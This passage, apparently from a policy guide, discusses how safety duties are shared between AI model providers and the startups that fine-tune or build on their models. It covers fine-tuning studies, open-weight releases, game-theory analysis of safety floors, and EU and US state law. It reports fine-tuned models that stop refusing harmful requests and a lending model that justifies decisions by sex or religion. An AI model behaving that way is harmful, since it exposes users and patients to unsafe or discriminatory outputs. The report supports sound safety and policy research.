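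The two studies covered different dangers, which may explain why they disagree. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that the same model often improved on one safety test and got worse on another. The developer's original test results are therefore a poor guide to the fine-tuned version, even though fine-tuning does not reliably make a model less safe in every respect.

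These experiments also leave out the most important risk for the notes company, which is that fine-tuning could cause a model to drop a diagnosis. Nearly all of them measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which doctors seldom make when they want a summary. The company would have to test for dropped diagnoses with clinical notes.

Seth and colleagues conclude that the firm that did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, since the damage is in its version of the model and not in the original developer's. But that firm may not know its model is damaged. Most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning has made their model less safe, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Estimating the damage reliably requires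 several rounds of fine-tuning and testing with different settings, which Fraser and colleagues acknowledge is costly.

Repair can take much less time than testing. One method raised the medical assistant's refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% in 4.3 seconds without lowering its exam score, though the rate was still below the original 87.0%. A badly adjusted version of another method cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, so the company would need someone who could tell whether a repair had helped or done harm.

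The provider has more to do when a startup fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's own service. The startup can't repair the weights because it doesn't have them, while the provider runs the training and can test every customised version before deploying it. Qi and colleagues consider this kind of check straightforward to enforce for closed models. The developer of an open model can only require the check in its licence and hope that people comply.

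### Testing the whole product

A startup that never fine-tunes a model can still turn a safe model into an unsafe product. Neumann and Singh describe a company chatbot for employees' mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and the software retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate service classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a suitable response to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about someone who was having a bad day. Every part did roughly what its maker intended, so a test of the language model would have found nothing wrong.

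Tests of a finished product have the opposite weakness, because they can show that something went wrong but not why. If a summary from the notes company omits an operation, the model may have left it out, or the company's software may not have sent the model that page of the file. The company can tell which happened only if it keeps a record of what it sent. Neumann and Singh recommend that auditors trace how the parts affect one another, but they argue from examples and do not measure how many faults this would catch.

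Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assess loans. On a general safety test, the share of harmful requests it refused fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On hostile requests they wrote about fair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After repairs, the model refused 97.5% of harmful requests on the general test, more than it had before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of its lending answers still showed the bias.

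The original model was therefore already unfit for this task, though its general score did not show this. A provider could hardly write a specialised test for every field its customers work in, but a lender can write one for lending and the notes company can write one for clinical summaries.

Firms that rent a model also need to repeat their tests when the provider changes it. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of Li and colleagues' medical questions, compared with 0.2% for the earlier GPT-5.3. Both rates are low, and another OpenAI model graded the answers, so the gap may not be exact. But a newer model is not necessarily safer for a particular use, even if it is better overall.

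Adding a filter does not remove the need for a test either. Li and colleagues tried four filtering systems and found that they prevented some unsafe answers but blocked questions unreliably and often gave users no safe alternative. In a summariser, a filter that blocks too much could itself be dangerous, because patients' records include overdoses and poisonings that a doctor needs to read about.

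### What an open release changes

When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it gave up several of the measures in the provider's column. It can still monitor customers who use the model through its own service, but it can't see how people use copies they have downloaded or switch those copies off. If it discovers a serious fault, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but nobody has to install the new version or read the warning. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer whose weights leak is in the same position.

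Developers therefore have to do more before release. Partnership on AI cites a recommendation that they test open models to a higher standard than closed ones, because developers have fewer ways to correct mistakes in them. It also suggests releasing a model first through an API, where the developer can watch how people use it, and publishing the weights later. Filters supplied with the model help a careful startup, but anyone can leave them out. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer must first find out about a violation and then pay to enforce the terms.

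Open weights also involve hosting services such as Hugging Face, which distribute models and in some cases run them for customers over the internet. A service that only distributes a model can check files and remove dangerous models from its site, but it cannot monitor copies that people have downloaded. A service that runs the model can monitor requests much as the original provider would. The notes company could use such a service instead of buying its own machines. It would regain some outside monitoring, but from a firm that did not train the model and may know little more about its faults than the notes company does.

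### The notes company before and after a switch

If the notes company moved to an open-weight model on its own machines, its share of the work would change as follows. The marks mean the same as in the earlier table.

| Control measure | Renting through an API | Running open weights itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training for safe behaviour | Cannot: the provider does it | Alone: the company can add to the developer's training, if it has the skill |
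| Testing the model | With help: relies on the provider's results | With help: relies on the developer's published results, and can also inspect the weights |
| Testing the whole product | Alone, using customers' notes | Alone, but must start again with the new model |
| Input and output filters | Alone, in addition to the provider's | Alone, with no provider's filters behind them |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Alone | Alone |
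| Human approval | Alone: builds the step that doctors carry out | Alone: the same step |
| Monitoring the product for errors | Alone, using doctors' corrections | Alone, using doctors' corrections |
| Monitoring for misuse across the model's customers | Cannot: the provider does it | Cannot: nobody can see all the copies |
| Incident response | With help: the provider can look for the cause and correct the model | With help: the developer may explain a fault but cannot correct the company's copy |
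| Updating or withdrawing the model | Cannot: the provider decides | Alone: the company decides |

Permissions, approval and error monitoring stay the same, because they never depended on who held the weights. The largest gain is control over versions. The company could keep a model that had passed its tests for as long as it liked, and nobody could withdraw it overnight, as happened when Anthropic had to withdraw two of its models in June 2026. Patients' notes could also stay on machines that the company or a hospital controls.

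In exchange, the company would have to do the provider's safety work itself. If researchers reported a fault in the model, for example, someone would have to notice the report, decide whether the fault affected summaries and install a correction. Before switching, the company should name the employee who will do each of these jobs. If it can't, continuing to rent or paying a hosting service is probably safer.

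If the company fine-tuned the open model, it would have to repeat both the general safety tests and its own clinical tests on the new version. It could postpone this work by first checking whether better instructions are enough.

### Whether responsibility should follow control

*Responsibility follows control* proposes that each firm answer for the choices it controlled. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, distributors for showing where a model came from and keeping its files intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this with road safety, where governments set standards for carmakers, test drivers before licensing them and can revoke a bar's licence. Each rule applies to someone who controls a different decision.

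The principle works well when it is clear which firm has control. If the notes company lets its software write to patients' records without a doctor's approval, the provider cannot restore that step and should not have to answer for it. If the provider replaces its model without warning and summaries get worse, the notes company could not have prevented the change. But it could have noticed the decline and stopped using the model, so it would share responsibility for any harm that continued for weeks.

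This principle is harder to apply when a firm chooses to give up control, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. If responsibility depended on who had control at the moment of harm, a developer could escape it by publishing its weights, however little it had tested the model. The essay avoids this result by treating the release as a choice the developer controls. Moonshot would then be responsible for the tests it ran and the dangers it could have foreseen in July 2026, but not for a hospital that stopped checking summaries a year later.

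The essay still supports publishing weights. It argues that governments should block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

Startups also give up control, sometimes for good reasons. Suppose a hospital asks the notes company to delete its copies of all summaries after one day to protect patients' privacy. If the company agrees, it can no longer investigate an error that a doctor reports a month later. It should still be responsible for finding a substitute, such as a log that the hospital keeps, because a firm that gives up a means of control can usually foresee what it will no longer be able to do.

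A startup that fine-tunes a model has complete control over its copy but may not know that the safeguards are weaker. If a firm were responsible only for dangers it knew about, one that never tested its model would be better off than one that tested and found a fault. Barrett and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because it covers capabilities that a firm could have developed. Almost any firm that can fine-tune a model can also run some safety tests on the result.

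How much testing to expect is less clear. Qi and colleagues argue that a company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app must make the same safety investment as the original developer. Taken literally, that would stop nearly every small firm from fine-tuning, even when its changes are harmless. Barrett and colleagues ask only that firms that substantially extend a model consider following the guidance for developers. A reasonable compromise would be for the startup to retest whatever its fine-tuning could have changed, using the developer's tests where available. The startup would need the developer's documentation to do this, which is one reason to settle access to it by contract.

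More than one party may also have had control over the same failure. When a false diagnosis of diabetes entered a London patient's record, both the supplier of the summary tool and the staff member who saved the summary could have prevented it. The principle makes both responsible, but it does not settle how much the law should require of each, or whether a duty on one would make the other less careful.

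## Deciding whether one firm or both should bear the duty

When both a provider and a startup could prevent a failure, a regulator has to decide which of them must do so. The economics of accidents traditionally places the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, a party lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose the notes company's software sometimes files a summary under the wrong patient. The company could fix the fault in an afternoon, whereas the provider could at best train its model to notice mismatched names. The duty belongs with the company, because a second duty on the provider would add cost for very little benefit.

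In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawyers and policymakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) similarly look for the actor best positioned to prevent a harm, considering candidates from chip makers to end users.

The rule works less well when one party's care is not enough. The economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents in which both parties' care affects the risk, such as a collision between a car and a bicycle. The same is often true when two firms build one product. The table uses invented figures for the yearly cost of errors in the notes company's summaries.

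| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Provider only | $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Startup only | $15,000 | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| Both firms | $25,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |

A regulator choosing only one firm would pick the startup and stop at $65,000, even though spending another $10,000 at the provider would prevent $40,000 more harm. But if the startup's checks alone had cut the harm to $5,000, the provider's work would not have been worth the $10,000. The regulator therefore has to know how much one firm's care adds when the other is already careful, which is harder to find out than either firm's costs.

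Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, argues in Fast Company Middle East that a regulator should ask which contributions the whole chain needs, and how a duty on one firm will change what the others do, instead of looking for one best-placed actor.

### Three policies for startups that modify models

Williams and colleagues compare three policies for downstream developers, the firms that modify another company's model. They assume the original developer already has safety duties.

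One policy is to place duties directly on the startups. The main advantage is that a regulator can stop a dangerous modification without waiting for the provider to notice and act. Well-meaning startups would also know what they had to do. The duties could be light, such as registering with the regulator or updating the provider's documentation. Some providers write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A startup might only have to show that its modified version still fits the provider's safety case, which is far less than the full safety investment that Qi and colleagues would require.

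There are too many of these firms for a regulator to examine all their safety cases closely. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. There may also be too few experts to write the safety cases. Some startups would leave the market because of the cost, and others would ignore the rule, expecting nobody to check. A regulator could exempt firms below a certain headcount or amount of computing, but a small firm can make a dangerous change cheaply.

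Another policy is to make providers guard against what their customers might do. There are far fewer providers than customers, and many already take some of the necessary steps. Williams and colleagues suggest that a provider could test how much more dangerous its model becomes after likely modifications, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, and withdraw access from those who remove safeguards. It could also refuse, or check more carefully, any fine-tuning that uses more than a set share of the original training compute, such as 10%.

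If the law bound only the provider, a cautious provider might ban useful modifications along with harmful ones. It might also keep customers' data for long periods to prove that it was monitoring them, which would be a serious problem for a company that handles clinical notes. Most such measures are impractical once a developer has published its model's weights. A regulator might also have no direct way to stop a startup that had made a model dangerous.

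The remaining policy is to add no new duties and rely on existing law and voluntary guidance. Tort law, which lets people sue for harm, already requires reasonable care. It can cover dangers that no regulator foresaw, and it applies only after harm has happened, so startups need not spend money on speculative risks. Governments can produce guidance faster than legislation and use it to test a requirement before making it compulsory. Guidance could also give a small startup grounds to ask its provider for test results. Some legal scholars argue that general law handles new technology better than special rules, which tend to protect established companies.

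An injured patient would struggle to use this approach, though, because they would have to prove that a firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury, while the firm held nearly all the evidence. Courts also develop new rules slowly, and a startup with little money can ignore voluntary guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining the three: guidance for everyone, duties on providers to plan for modifications, and close monitoring of startups to see whether they need duties too. They were surprised by how few confirmed cases of harm they could trace to a modified model. That is only weak evidence for waiting to impose duties on startups, because reports of harm rarely establish whether anyone had modified the model.

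If duties on startups become necessary, Williams and colleagues suggest limiting them to firms that modify an already regulated model. The duties would cover a firm that had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or that had another reason, such as a warning from the provider, to believe its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Covered firms would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

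This test would catch a firm that deliberately removed a model's refusals, but it could easily miss a startup that accidentally weakened the safeguards by fine-tuning a model on clinical conversations and never checked. Such accidental damage is common in experiments, so providers should warn startups about the risk of ordinary fine-tuning as well as obvious misuse. A startup that had received this warning could hardly say it had no reason to test.

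### Regulating uses instead of models

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators choose their targets by an AI system's function and consequences, and consider its technical properties only in narrow circumstances. The Center for Data Innovation's call to watch operators reflects a similar approach.

The argument for setting rules by use is that the same model can summarise a surgeon's notes and suggest recipes, which need very different precautions. A rule for clinical summaries can require a clinician's approval and limit the rate of missed allergies. It also stays relevant when training methods change, unlike a threshold based on training compute.

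In practice, a rule about how AI is used often applies only to startups, because the startup sells the product for that use. But such a rule can also cover providers. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* also calls for regulators to examine the entire chain of risk. A rule on clinical summaries could, for example, require any provider that sells to medical software companies to give them relevant test results and warn them before it replaces a model.

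### How a duty on the startup could make the product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Their game has one provider and one startup, and it runs in four steps:

1. A regulator announces a safety floor for the provider, the startup, both or neither.
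2. The provider chooses how safe to make its model, or walks away.
3. The startup sees that choice and decides how much safety to add, or walks away. It cannot reduce what the provider has done.
4. The product earns revenue, which the firms split in agreed shares. If either firm has walked away, both earn nothing.

The published game also lets the firms invest in performance. If safety work makes performance neither cheaper nor dearer, the choices about safety follow from two equations:

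provider's earnings = δ × r × s − a × p²

startup's earnings = (1 − δ) × r × s − b × (s − p)²

Here p is the provider's safety level and s is the safety of the final product. Customers pay r for each unit of safety, and the provider receives a share δ of that revenue. The cost coefficients, a for the provider and b for the startup, each multiply a squared term, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. This is realistic enough because a firm can usually remove its most obvious errors cheaply but must work much harder to find rare ones.

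The startup moves last, so its choice comes first in the calculation. It keeps adding safety until the next bit would cost more than it earns, which gives:

s = p + (1 − δ) × r ÷ (2 × b)

If a safety floor is higher than this, the startup goes exactly to the floor, as long as it still earns something. The provider can predict all of this. Without a floor, every unit of safety it adds raises the final product by one unit, so its best choice is:

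p = δ × r ÷ (2 × a)

Suppose a, b and r all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, the provider raises safety to 0.25 and the startup adds another 0.25, for a final safety of 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 on the startup alone, just below the product's current safety of 0.5. The provider can now invest nothing, because the startup must then reach 0.49 by itself. The startup receives 0.245, spends 0.2401 and keeps 0.0049, which is still better than abandoning the product. The provider receives 0.245 and spends nothing, so it prefers this to the 0.1875 it earned before. Final safety falls to 0.49, and the startup does nearly all the work for almost no profit.

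The same comparison shows which floors are harmful. If the provider invests nothing, it earns half of the floor the startup has to meet, which is more than 0.1875 only when the floor is above 0.375. A lower floor changes nothing, and a floor of 0.5 leaves the product as safe as it was without a rule. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter for floors near 0.375.

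The table compares this with other rules, using the same equations.

| Safety floor | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider earns | Startup earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.38 on the startup | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| 0.49 on the startup | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on the startup | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
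| 0.5 on the provider, 1 on the startup | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the startup alone produces a safe product. The provider has to help, because if the startup left, neither firm would earn anything. But the provider helps only enough to keep the startup from leaving, so the startup loses its entire profit. The calculation somewhat exaggerates this loss because it leaves out performance. With performance included at the same costs and prices, each firm earns a further 0.1875, so a floor of 0.49 would cut the startup's earnings by about half instead of nearly eliminating them.

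Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful floor exists whenever costs follow this squared form, the firms share revenue, and both would invest in safety and performance without a rule. Their proof starts from the outcomes in which the startup exceeds its floor. These were already possible before the rule, so the rule gives the provider no new reason to choose one. If the provider changes its behaviour, it must move to a level at which the startup only just complies. As the floor rises towards the safety the firms would have reached anyway, the provider loses less revenue by cutting back but still saves the cost of its safety work, and eventually the saving exceeds the loss. In the example, the provider saves 0.0625 and loses half the gap between the floor and 0.5, so cutting back pays once that gap is smaller than 0.125.

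The range of harmful floors narrows when the provider takes a smaller share of the revenue. If it takes 20% instead of half, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 do harm. A provider whose fees are a small part of the price of medical software would gain less from cutting back than the main example suggests.

### Why floors on both firms can help

In the table, a floor of 0.5 on the provider and 1 on the startup doubles safety and raises both firms' earnings. This may seem odd, because if the higher level is more profitable for both firms, they could have agreed to it without a regulator.

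The startup and the provider could agree to invest 0.5 each, but the startup would gain by breaking the agreement. Once the provider had invested 0.5, the startup would earn 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5, but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The provider would then earn 0.125, less than with no agreement at all. Because it expects this, the provider never makes the larger investment. A legal floor on the startup's investment prevents the startup from breaking its promise, and economists call such a rule a commitment device. The startup can in turn count on the provider's contribution.

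Laufer and colleagues prove that lower floors, set slightly above what the firms would do anyway, can also help both firms if safety and performance do not affect each other's cost too strongly. For instance, floors of 0.3 on the provider and 0.6 on the startup raise each firm's earnings from 0.1875 to 0.21.

Even a duty on both firms does not guarantee a safer product. In the example, with a floor of 0.1 on the provider and 0.45 on the startup, the provider would drop to 0.1 and the product to 0.45, less safe than with no rule. A provider floor of at least 0.25, the level the provider would have chosen anyway, prevents this. The startup always adds at least 0.25 if it stays in the market, so the product cannot fall below 0.5. A regulator worried about this effect could therefore start by requiring providers to maintain their current level of safety.

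Laufer and colleagues also let the firms renegotiate, after hearing about the rule, how they split revenue. In 49,686 simulated games, harmful floors still appeared under each of three bargaining methods. These floors covered a narrow range and had a modest effect on safety, while the rules that benefited both firms covered a wider range. More elaborate contracts might solve the problem without regulation, but Laufer and colleagues did not test them.

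### Whether real firms would behave this way

The game treats safety as a single number that both firms add to. This makes it easy for the provider to cut back, because the startup can always make up the difference. In practice, one firm cannot always do the other's safety work. The notes company cannot retrain a model it rents, so if the provider stopped training its model to admit uncertainty, the company might fail to reach its floor however much it spent. The provider would then lose a customer, so it is more likely to cut back on work that a startup can also do, such as filtering outputs or testing the model on medical questions. The game also assumes that a regulator can measure safety, but the makers of clinical summaries do not even agree on how to count hallucinations.

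The game also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) describes how Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over its competitors. The prevailing view in the industry was that "safety doesn't sell". If that were true of AI products, firms in the game would invest nothing in safety without a rule, and a weak floor could not make matters worse. A weak floor is most dangerous where the market already rewards safety to some extent. Medical software is probably such a market, because hospitals can ask for test results, but the patients harmed by a bad summary rarely choose the software.

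Neither firm in the game pays damages when the product hurts someone. A provider that expected to be sued over faults in its model would have another reason to keep working on safety, so liability would probably weaken the effect. The game also assumes that every firm meets its floor. A startup that could ignore the rule without being caught might do very little safety work, and if the provider had cut back expecting the startup's help, the product would be even less safe.

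Competition between providers could reduce the problem. A startup under a strict floor saves money by choosing a model that is already safe, and Laufer and colleagues think this could plausibly discourage providers from cutting back. Competition would help only if startups could compare models' safety before buying. The notes company could compare published test results, but it has little power to demand better ones.

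Most providers sell to many startups, which changes their incentives. If ten identical startups rented the model in the example, the provider would invest 2.5 without a rule, because its work would earn money from all ten products, and each product would reach a safety level of 2.75. A floor on just one startup could lead the provider to cut its investment only to 2.25. A rule for clinical summaries alone therefore gives a large provider little reason to invest less in the safety of a model that it also sells to banks and law firms. A floor on all ten startups would be much more dangerous, since any level between about 1.6 and 2.75 would reduce safety. These results support regulating particular uses and weigh against a weak rule that applies to every startup.

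Nobody has measured the effect in the AI industry. Laufer and colleagues present their results as proof of what can happen, not as a prediction about any law. They offer comparisons with other industries instead of data. In the 1990s, American courts held the internet company Prodigy liable for a user's post because it moderated content, but not CompuServe, which did no moderation. Congress stepped in partly because companies might have decided it was safer not to moderate. This is good evidence that firms respond to where the law places responsibility, but the comparison is limited because the courts penalised a company for making an effort that a safety floor would require.

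Amazon's use of delivery contractors is a closer comparison. Investigations documented fatal crashes involving these contractors, and the strict financial and managerial policies that put them under pressure. Amazon denied liability, saying the contractors were responsible. As in the game, a large company could influence safety while a smaller one bore the duty. But the comparison does not show that the rules backfired by making the roads less safe than they would have been with no rules.

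The evidence is therefore too weak to reject every duty that falls only on startups. But it is a good reason to be careful about the common practice of setting a legal standard slightly below what products on the market already achieve. Such a rule would seem cheap to comply with and uncontroversial, but it would set the standard at just the level where the game predicts trouble.

### Choosing for a particular product

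A regulator can decide separately for each control measure whether one firm or both should bear the duty. If only one firm can carry out a measure, that firm should bear the duty. The cheapest-avoider rule and the principle that responsibility follows control both lead to this result.

If either firm could do the whole job, the duty should normally go to the one that can do it more cheaply. For example, the provider should be responsible for keeping a model from revealing private training data.

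Shared duties make sense for measures that need work from both firms, such as preventing a summary from leaving out an allergy. The provider can reduce omissions in general, and the notes company can test for the ones that matter to doctors. A regulator could require the notes company to meet a standard for finished summaries, and require the provider to keep running its existing tests, publish the results and report known weaknesses. The provider's duty can be light at first, because its main purpose is to stop the provider from leaving the work to its customers.

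If the notes company trained its own model, it would bear all these duties itself. If training became cheaper, more startups would be in that position, and a regulator would worry less about one firm relying on another and more about supervising all the startups.

Assigning a duty is harder with open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away receives no share of the startup's revenue. In the game, such a developer would choose to invest nothing in safety, and any safety floor would make it cancel the release. Real developers such as Moonshot also earn money from their own services, so they have more reason to invest than the developer in the game. Still, a costly duty could stop some of them from publishing weights. For most open models, a reasonable duty would require the developer to test the model before release and document it clearly, and the startup would be responsible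 for testing its own version and its finished product.

Before imposing any new duty on startups, a regulator should record which safety tests providers run, which filters they supply and what they tell customers. If providers cut back afterwards, the regulator could detect the change by comparing their practices with this record, and raise their duties before the products became less safe.

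## Checking which legal duties apply to a firm of a given size

Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have already set some of these duties, mostly based on how much compute a firm used in training, its yearly revenue and the size of its staff. A founder can find out roughly which duties apply to a company by answering five questions in order.

| Question | What the answer decides |
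|---|---|
| Did the firm train a model? | If it only rents one, the duties of a model provider nearly always fall on the company it rents from. |
| How much compute did the training use? | EU duties begin at about 10^23 FLOP and become much heavier above 10^25. California and New York start above 10^26. |
| Did the firm modify someone else's model? | In the EU, it becomes a model provider if it used more than a third of the original training compute. |
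| What was its revenue last year? | In California and New York, a frontier developer with more than $500 million has the heaviest duties. In the EU, a firm's size affects its paperwork and fines but rarely whether a duty applies. |
| Is the use high-risk? | If so, the EU puts duties on the finished product, whatever the size of the model inside it. |

A startup that trains its own model and sells software built on it can have duties for both the model and the product.

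### The European lines at 10^23 and 10^25

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which gives a firm little help in classifying its own model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat a model as probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this threshold because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model of that size would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and the run would cost about $250,000 at the midpoint prices used earlier.

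Some models above the compute threshold fall outside the rules. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is too narrow if it can only transcribe speech or only play chess. A model below the threshold can still be covered if its abilities are unusually broad. The Commission says it will enforce the Act according to its guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

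The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative, but they must still produce the copyright policy and the summary. A developer loses the exemption if it charges commercial users or requires products with many users to get a separate licence. If the notes company switched to a smaller open model, it might have no legal right to the developer's documentation.

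If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the provider must also test the model (including with hostile inputs), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights of such a model does not exempt the provider from any duties.

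A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has crossed or will cross 10^25 floating-point operations. Companies reserve computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep counting during and after training, since later work on the same model adds to the total.

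The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission treats them as managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. This argument could become more useful every year, because the most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

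### When a modifier becomes a model provider

Fine-tuning almost never turns a startup into a model provider. Under the Commission's test, a startup becomes one if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which costs about $8 million at midpoint prices.

Providers often keep their training compute secret. When they do, the startup compares its own compute with a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or with a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model.

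A startup that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the startup takes on the full set of duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. When a startup fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service, it may be unclear which of them made the modification. The Commission would decide case by case and take into account who controls the model's weights, which favours the startup.

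The Commission justifies the test by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. It admits that few modifications are this large today. But the test is a poor measure of danger. Seth and colleagues' medical assistant became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on 8,000 consultations. If the consultations averaged 500 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 7×10^16 FLOP. That much computing would cost less than a dollar and is several hundred thousand times below even the lower fallback limit.

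A startup can also become a model provider without training anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids using its model in the EU, and a startup sells a product built on the model there anyway, the Commission treats the startup as the model's provider. A founder who chooses an open model should check its licence for such a ban.

### High-risk uses and the Digital Omnibus

A firm that has no duties for a model may still have duties for its product. The Act lists certain uses as high-risk in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval under other EU laws. The notes company therefore has to find out whether its software is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A tool that only shortens notes might not be one, but a tool that suggests a diagnosis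 probably is.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave firms more time to comply with the Act. It moved the date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the December 2027 date comes under the rules only if the firm substantially modifies it later, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption gives firms a reason to release a product early and change it as little as possible, which could discourage safety improvements.

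The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards, which would let a firm show compliance by following a published method. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament keeps up to date. Small firms probably benefit most from waiting, because they can least afford to design their own compliance methods.

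The Omnibus also created a category of "small mid-cap" firms. These are too big to count as small or medium-sized, but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. They can now use simplified documentation, face more proportionate expectations on quality management, get priority access to regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing a product under an authority's supervision) and have special limits on fines. Smaller firms already had most of this help, so the twelve-person notes company gains little now, but the category would matter if the company grew to 300 people.

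The dates for other duties have not changed. Since 2 August 2026, firms have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers of new systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output so that machines can detect it. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Firms must also take measures to help their staff understand the AI they work with, but they need not guarantee that any employee reaches a set level of understanding.

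Small firms and academic critics disagree about how much the Omnibus helps. ACT, a trade group whose members had complained that the high-risk duties were out of proportion for small companies, welcomed the amendments in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) because they address several of those complaints. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) also argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real and believes the EU has mainly given itself more time. The details support Raposo on the main point. Lewis Silkin notes that the underlying obligations, such as risk management and technical documentation, are unchanged, so a startup that could not afford them in 2026 will still face most of them in 2027.

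### How the EU enforces its rules for models

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

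The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including how much compute a company used.

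The AI Office unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Epoch AI projects 357 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2030, which would mean about ten for each staff member to follow. With so few staff, the AI Office is likely to concentrate on the largest providers, and a startup whose model slightly exceeds 10^23 FLOP may not hear from it for years.

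The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI products when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. A startup that trains a general-purpose model and puts it into its own software will answer to the AI Office for both, while the notes company will normally answer to a national authority.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

American state laws set much higher thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois SB 315 has a similar structure. All three address catastrophes, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, rather than errors like a wrong diagnosis in a summary.

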